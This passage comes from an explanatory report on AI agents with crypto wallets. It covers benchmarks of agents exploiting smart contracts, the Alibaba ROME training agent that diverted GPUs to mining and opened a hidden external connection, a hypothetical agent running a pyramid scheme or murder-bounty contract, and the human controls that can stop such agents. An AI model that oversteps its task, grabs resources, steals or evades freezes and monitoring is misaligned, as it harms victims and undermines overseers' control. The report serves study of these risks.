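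An anonymous security researcher rescued the money that one of the two flaws put at risk and returned it to its owners. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents discovered it.

The cost of finding flaws will probably fall. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) needed for a successful exploit dropped by 70%. The total cost of a search would not necessarily fall as much, because most of the $3,476 spent on GPT-5's search went on contracts where it found nothing. The researchers say attackers could reduce this waste by screening out unpromising contracts first, and they expect more capable agents to succeed on some contracts that current ones miss.

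### Scores in 2026

Researchers tested newer models several times in the first half of 2026, with very different results.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws from past security audits. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. But the agents worked on a clean test blockchain rather than a copy of a real one, and the flaws were already public. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts, found at least four flaws in the dataset that auditors had rated severe but that nobody could exploit in practice.

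*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, March 2026) tried a harder version, using 22 real thefts that took place after the release of every model tested. Five agent set-ups made 110 attempts in total, and none succeeded, even though the best agent detected 65% of the flaws.

This complete failure contrasts sharply with Opus 4.5's 65% success rate on recent SCONE-bench cases. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. Peng and colleagues required agents to collect information from the copied blockchain and prepare the necessary tokens themselves, while SCONE-bench gave them a lot of information, a huge starting balance and eight attempts. An agent trying to steal money on its own would face conditions closer to those in Peng and colleagues' test.

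Anthropic's researchers updated SCONE-bench in May 2026, using 12 thefts reported after 1 January that year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the general public, partly because of its ability to develop exploits.

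Cheng and colleagues calculate that revenue doubled every 0.7 months among models since Opus 4.5. They compared those models on the same 12 cases, so the newer ones were clearly better, but a doubling time from so few cases is very uncertain. We also can't compare the $35 million with the $4.6 million from December, because the contracts in the two tests held different amounts of money. Mythos Preview solved every case, so a stronger model could improve on its score only by taking more from each contract.

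*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, is a larger test in which agents try to reproduce 200 past thefts. It gave the agents the type of flaw in each contract and the part of the code that contained it. GPT-5.5 did best, recovering on average 43.7% of what the original attacker had made. It took a simulated $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 in total. A thief could not expect anything like that return, because every contract in the test had a known flaw, while the agents could exploit only two of the 2,849 new contracts.

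Huang and colleagues also tried to check for memorisation. Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on thefts before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones. They say the later thefts postdate every model's training data, but this is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues give June 2025 as the cutoff even for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7's training data may include reports of some of the later thefts, so the true effect of memorisation could be larger.

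| Date | Test | Best exploitation result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SCONE-bench, thefts after 1 June 2025 | Opus 4.5: 13 of 20 cases, $3.7 million |
| February 2026 | EVMbench | GPT-5.3-Codex: 71.0% |
| March 2026 | Peng and colleagues' recent thefts | No success in 110 attempts |
| May 2026 | Updated SCONE-bench | Mythos Preview: 12 of 12 cases, $35 million |
| June 2026 | CyberChainBench | GPT-5.5: 43.7% of the original profit, on average |

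The newest of these scores is about six months old, and models have improved greatly since, so current models would probably do better on all five tests. An ordinary user might still get worse results than Huang and colleagues, who ran their main tests with safety filters turned off where possible.

### Mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how an agent began mining cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work that helps to run a blockchain in return for new coins. This happened while the team was training a model called ROME with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The agent could run code on the company's cloud servers.

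Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team had not noticed anything wrong in the training results, and first suspected a badly configured server or an outside intruder.

The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also saw in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and opened a hidden connection to a computer outside Alibaba. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

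Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the incident to wider attention in March. The title's "freed itself" overstates the evidence, since the agent kept running on Alibaba's servers. *Let It Flow* does not report how much the agent mined or identify a wallet that received the coins. The agent would have gained nothing from mining without a wallet it could use.

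Nobody had told the agent to make money, and its developers learned of the mining from a firewall. The team explains the behaviour as a side effect of learning to use tools under reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose mining. It may have been pursuing resources, or it may have reproduced a common type of script from its training data. Repeating the training with small changes and checking whether the agent mined again could help to distinguish these explanations.

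### What each route needs

An agent needs a lot of starting capital to cover its running costs by trading with modest returns. At an estimated dollar an hour, running a coding agent nonstop costs $8,760 a year. An agent with $10,000 to trade would have to earn 88% a year to cover that, while one with $1 million would need less than 1%.

Better models would not necessarily make trading more profitable for agents. In futures trading, one side's gain is the other side's loss, and the exchange also charges fees. A better model would make money only while it outperformed the traders on the other side, and many of them would soon be using similar models.

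An agent that pays for computing power to mine cryptocurrency will rarely earn enough to cover the cost. Stealing the computing power avoids that cost but creates unusual network traffic that can be detected. A more capable model might be better at breaking into other people's computers or avoiding notice, but it would mine little faster than a simple program on the same processor.

An agent needs an audience to earn money from gifts or token sales. A more entertaining or persuasive model might attract a larger one, but people's attention is limited, and thousands of agents already compete for it. An agent that sells services needs customers, and most x402 sellers have struggled to find them.

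Exploiting flawed contracts depends mainly on skill, so of the ways to earn money, it would benefit most directly from better models. It requires no audience or customers, and a search can start with $1.22. It is also theft, and the income would be very uneven. In the full set of past thefts collected by Huang and colleagues, the median attacker made $49,000, while the average was $2.1 million because a few attackers took enormous sums.

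Better models also help defenders, who can search a contract for flaws before putting money in it. That would leave fewer flaws for agents to exploit, especially in new contracts. Older ones are harder to protect. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in the collection let their developers replace the code after launch. When a developer finds a flaw in one of the others, the money is safe only if its owners can move it out before an attacker exploits the flaw.

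## Who could have stopped these agents

If an agent steals money or sets up a fraudulent smart contract, switching it off will not undo the harm. Marino and Juels argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, that this makes agents with wallets a new kind of danger. Allen and colleagues point out in a 2026 survey, which Juels co-edited, that a wallet does not stop people from shutting down the agent's server.

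### Why wallets might be dangerous

Marino and Juels base their argument on four properties of blockchains:

- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government stands between a key and the ledger, so there is generally nobody who can freeze an account or halt a payment.
- **Immutability:** nobody can reverse a recorded payment or, in most cases, change a contract after deployment.
- **Pseudonymity:** the ledger shows addresses, not names.
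- **Trustless exchange:** strangers can do business without trusting each other, because a contract pays out automatically once its conditions are met.

In an invented example of the resulting harms, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract.

They call the first category of harm autonomy, meaning that the harm is hard to stop. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may go on attracting victims after the agent has shut down. Anonymity means that investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or to tell how many other agents are running similar ones. Automaticity could help an agent recruit accomplices. For example, the agent could bet on a politician's death in a prediction market and then publish a contract offering a reward for the killing. The killer would not need to trust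 the client, or even know that the client was a program. Such a contract cannot detect events outside the blockchain, so it would still need a reliable way to confirm the death.

Marino and Juels also worry that an agent could raise money through ordinary, harmless-looking trading and later spend it on computers for a cyberattack. They therefore want researchers to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself. Some tests of whether a model could copy itself to new machines already check whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

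The real cases they cite are Lobstar Wilde's tip, AIXBT's loss and the mining at Alibaba. These are less alarming than their invented example because people remained in control of all three systems. Pash restarted Lobstar Wilde after its crash, AIXBT's team changed its keys, and Alibaba's engineers traced the mining through their own logs. The first two cases are good evidence that nobody can reverse a payment, but they don't show that an agent is unstoppable.

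### Tests, limits and kill switches

The paper's proposed remedies start with testing before release. Developers would check whether an agent tends to create scam contracts or hide its payments with a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to obscure where they came from. They would also test agents that have no wallet, because a model may learn to use a blockchain without being given the tools.

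For agents that do get access, Marino and Juels suggest spending limits, wallets that also need a human's signature, reversible transactions, and kill switches in smart contracts. Exchanges and wallet companies would watch for suspicious activity by agents. Platforms that can freeze funds could also ask for a fingerprint or face scan before allowing an unusual payment, though an agent might trick the person into approving it.

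Some of these remedies already exist, such as the spending limits in Coinbase's wallets. They work best against accidents, because they depend on whoever sets up the agent or writes the contract to include them. A developer who fears a bug will add a kill switch, but an agent or a person planning a pyramid scheme can leave it out.

### What a wallet does not change

Allen and colleagues say that a wallet automates an agent's payments but does not make the agent autonomous. They accept the narrower claim that blockchains can process an agent's payment on the same terms as a person's. This matters when someone wants to block the payment.

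The two works are more compatible than they first appear. The survey's objection concerns a wallet by itself. Its summary warns that combining agents with cryptocurrency and decentralisation could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents", though the survey leaves open how realistic that threat is. Marino and Juels concede that exchanges and stablecoin issuers have some control, that the public ledger can expose people, and that Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once. Several of their remedies depend on these exceptions.

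The survey is right about the agents described so far, since nearly all of them had an operator who could turn them off. But turning an agent off would not bring back the money or disable a contract, as Marino and Juels point out. How well people are protected therefore depends on who else can act and how quickly.

### The key holder and the server operator

Whoever holds an agent's key can move its remaining money to safety in a single transaction, usually within seconds or minutes. A human key holder also gives victims somebody to sue. The Block reported that the ai16z team used its remaining treasury to settle with token holders. If the only key is in an enclave, no person can move the money, and a court order to hand it over may have no effect.

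The server's operator can stop the program almost instantly, but has to notice the problem first. Clanker and Aether created thirteen tokens in 28 minutes before Clanker's operators ended the loop. At Alibaba, the mining alerts recurred over several training runs before the team found the cause. Spore.fun's kill switch was automatic, so no one had to notice a problem, but it shut down agents for being unpopular rather than for causing harm.

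The company that rents out the server can also shut an agent down. Marino and Juels worry about agents that run on decentralised networks, where there may be no single machine to turn off. But tee_hee, the best-documented agent with a sealed key, ran on a single machine.

### The model's supplier

A company that sells access to a language model can close the agent's account. The agent's next request would then fail, and it could not make decisions unless its developer had arranged a substitute. The company can also see the text in which the model plans its next step, which the blockchain cannot show, so in principle it could notice a fraud before the agent sent any money.

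This control is weak when an agent's creator can run the model themselves. Truth Terminal was a modified Llama model, and nobody could have withdrawn the copy Ayrey had downloaded. An agent can also reach a model through an intermediary, as tee_hee did through OpenRouter, which makes it harder for the model's developer to know what the agent is. It is unclear whether any supplier has cut off a crypto agent because of what it did with money.

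### X suspends ElizaOS

A social network can cut an agent off from its audience there, though it cannot take the agent's money or stop its code. In June 2025, X suspended dozens of accounts linked to memecoins and crypto trading, including those of pump.fun and ElizaOS. The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* reported that the reason was unclear. Some users suspected misuse of livestreams or violations of the rules for software that connects to X.

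X also suspended the personal account of Shaw Walters, Eliza's founder, who blamed a dispute over money. According to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*, his company was already paying X more than $20,000 a year when X demanded that it buy a $600,000 annual licence. The company refused, and said in its lawsuit that the suspensions came without warning, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025).

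In its lawsuit, Eliza Labs also accused X of stealing ideas. It alleged that X asked for detailed technical documents while considering whether to restore the accounts, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then used them to build similar products with features such as 3D avatars and voice. X may have suspended the accounts simply because Eliza let developers run bots without paying X for an official connection.

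Eliza Labs and Walters sued X in federal court in San Francisco on 27 August 2025 under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolisation. They asked for damages, the return of their accounts, and a ruling that Section 230, which shields online platforms from many lawsuits, did not protect X when it suspended accounts to suppress competition.

The court never decided that question. It sent the case to Texas in October because Eliza Labs had agreed to a clause on where disputes would be heard, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025). On 23 December, MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed to drop all claims. The judge then dismissed the antitrust claims "with prejudice", which means Eliza Labs cannot bring them again, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against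 X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025).

X restored the accounts at about the same time, after a six-month ban. "It was really really hard without X," Walters wrote. "We almost died." The timing of the restoration suggests a deal, but neither side had announced one by 31 December, when MEXC published *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025). The token's price rose by more than 150% in a day but was still 83% below its November peak.

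X could act at once and without a court order, while Eliza Labs needed six months to get its accounts back. But the ban did not stop the project. Walters said the team finished its framework and moved holders to a new token during the ban, and other developers could keep running their own copies of the code. X had suspended a company and its founder, so the case is only indirect evidence of how a ban would affect an agent. A ban would probably do the most damage to an agent like Luna, whose income depended on publicity, and might have little effect on one that sold data through x402.

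### Freezing USDC

Circle can freeze an agent's USDC without access to the agent's key or server. It does this by adding the agent's address to a deny list, a control that Marino and Juels note in stablecoin contracts. The contract then blocks transfers of USDC from that address, even with a valid signature. So a freeze works when the key is in an enclave that no person can open.

The freeze takes effect once the blockchain records it, which takes seconds on a fast chain such as Base. Finding out which address to block and deciding whether to block it take longer. According to a Chainalysis report cited by Allen and colleagues, stablecoin issuers often freeze funds when they learn that criminals are using them.

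A thief can use that delay to trade the USDC for ether, which Circle does not control. The trade takes one transaction and leaves the USDC in a liquidity pool. Circle could freeze the pool's USDC, but that would mainly hurt the people who had deposited money there.

No company can block transfers of ether or SOL the way Circle can block transfers of USDC. Freysa and AIXBT lost ether, and Lobstar Wilde gave away a memecoin that no company could block either, so Circle could not have stopped any of these transfers. It could have helped afterwards only if the recipients had exchanged their gains for USDC and held it.

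Circle has more power over an agent that buys and sells services, because x402 payments are mostly in USDC. If Circle froze such an agent's address, the agent could not spend the USDC it held there. It might open another address for new income or switch to another stablecoin, if its customers and suppliers accepted the change. Marino and Juels note that some stablecoins have looser identity checks, and that money launderers still use stablecoins despite the issuers' controls.

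It is unclear whether Circle has ever frozen a crypto agent's money. The ledger would show that an address was on the deny list, but not whether a person or a program was using it.

### Exchanges

An agent usually needs an exchange to convert crypto into ordinary dollars. A regulated exchange can immediately turn away an agent without an identified owner or hold a suspicious withdrawal. It can also tell investigators who owns an account. Coinbase already gives agents in its customers' accounts no tool for withdrawing funds.

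This control often comes late, because an agent can trade, issue tokens and deceive people for months before it needs dollars. It could also look for an exchange with lax checks, or avoid exchanges by paying suppliers in stablecoins. Marino and Juels expect the growth of stablecoins to make exchanges less necessary. But an agent that holds USDC to avoid exchanges becomes more dependent on Circle.

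Selling tokens privately is another way to avoid a public exchange. Truth Terminal's foundation sold Fartcoin this way, but people had to approve the deal. An agent without human representatives might find it harder to persuade someone to take part in such a large sale.

### Whose agent is it?

These controls are easier to use when somebody knows who runs the agent. Ordinary websites also have trouble identifying agents. The main example in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Amazon blocked Muse two weeks later and complained that it did not identify itself as an AI. Meta said that users approved every purchase, but Amazon had no way to check those approvals. JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

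The best-known public register for blockchain agents is ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Registering an agent creates an NFT with an ID number. The NFT can point to a file describing the agent's services and how to reach them. A second register collects reviews. Neither register requires the agent's owner to prove who they are.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers downloaded the files the registrations pointed to and checked whether each file followed the standard and listed at least one service.

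| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total, had a valid file that listed a service. The number of agents doing useful work could be even smaller, because listing a service does not prove that anyone uses it. Agents can also operate without registering, so the study cannot be used to count all agents.

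Many entries came from mass registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, almost half of that blockchain's total. Across the three blockchains, 98,702 entries had usable descriptions, but these contained only 14,530 distinct texts. The 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of those entries.

### What registration proves

An entry shows which address owns the agent's NFT, but that address may not belong to the person running the agent. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 of the NFTs and passed 6,909 on to different addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 in a shared contract. Owners can also sell or give away an NFT, so a new owner can take over an agent's identity and reviews.

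The register offers investigators some help in tracing payments. An agent can list a separate address for receiving money, but only if the holder of that address signs to show consent. When the NFT is transferred, the contract deletes the listed address. Investigators could follow payments to the address and, if the money reached an exchange that had verified its customer's identity, might get a name from the exchange.

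Reviews can't replace knowing who is responsible for an agent. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable Sybils, which are accounts that one person or group controls but presents as independent. Without those accounts' reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left. The contract stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can still do so through an unconnected address. The median cost of manipulating a rating was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

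One review can also ruin a good record because the register accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, a single new review can change the average to t by giving the score

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review with a score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against using the raw average and expect other services to filter out unreliable reviewers. Such filtering would need a system for rating reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist.

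The Boston company Proof has a protocol, x401, that lets a website require evidence of whom an agent represents, backed by a government ID and a biometric signature. According to Daodu, the site can demand this before it approves a transaction. If shops and banks widely adopted x401, an agent without an identified owner would have much more trouble dealing with them. It could still trade in a Uniswap pool, where the contract requires only a valid signature.
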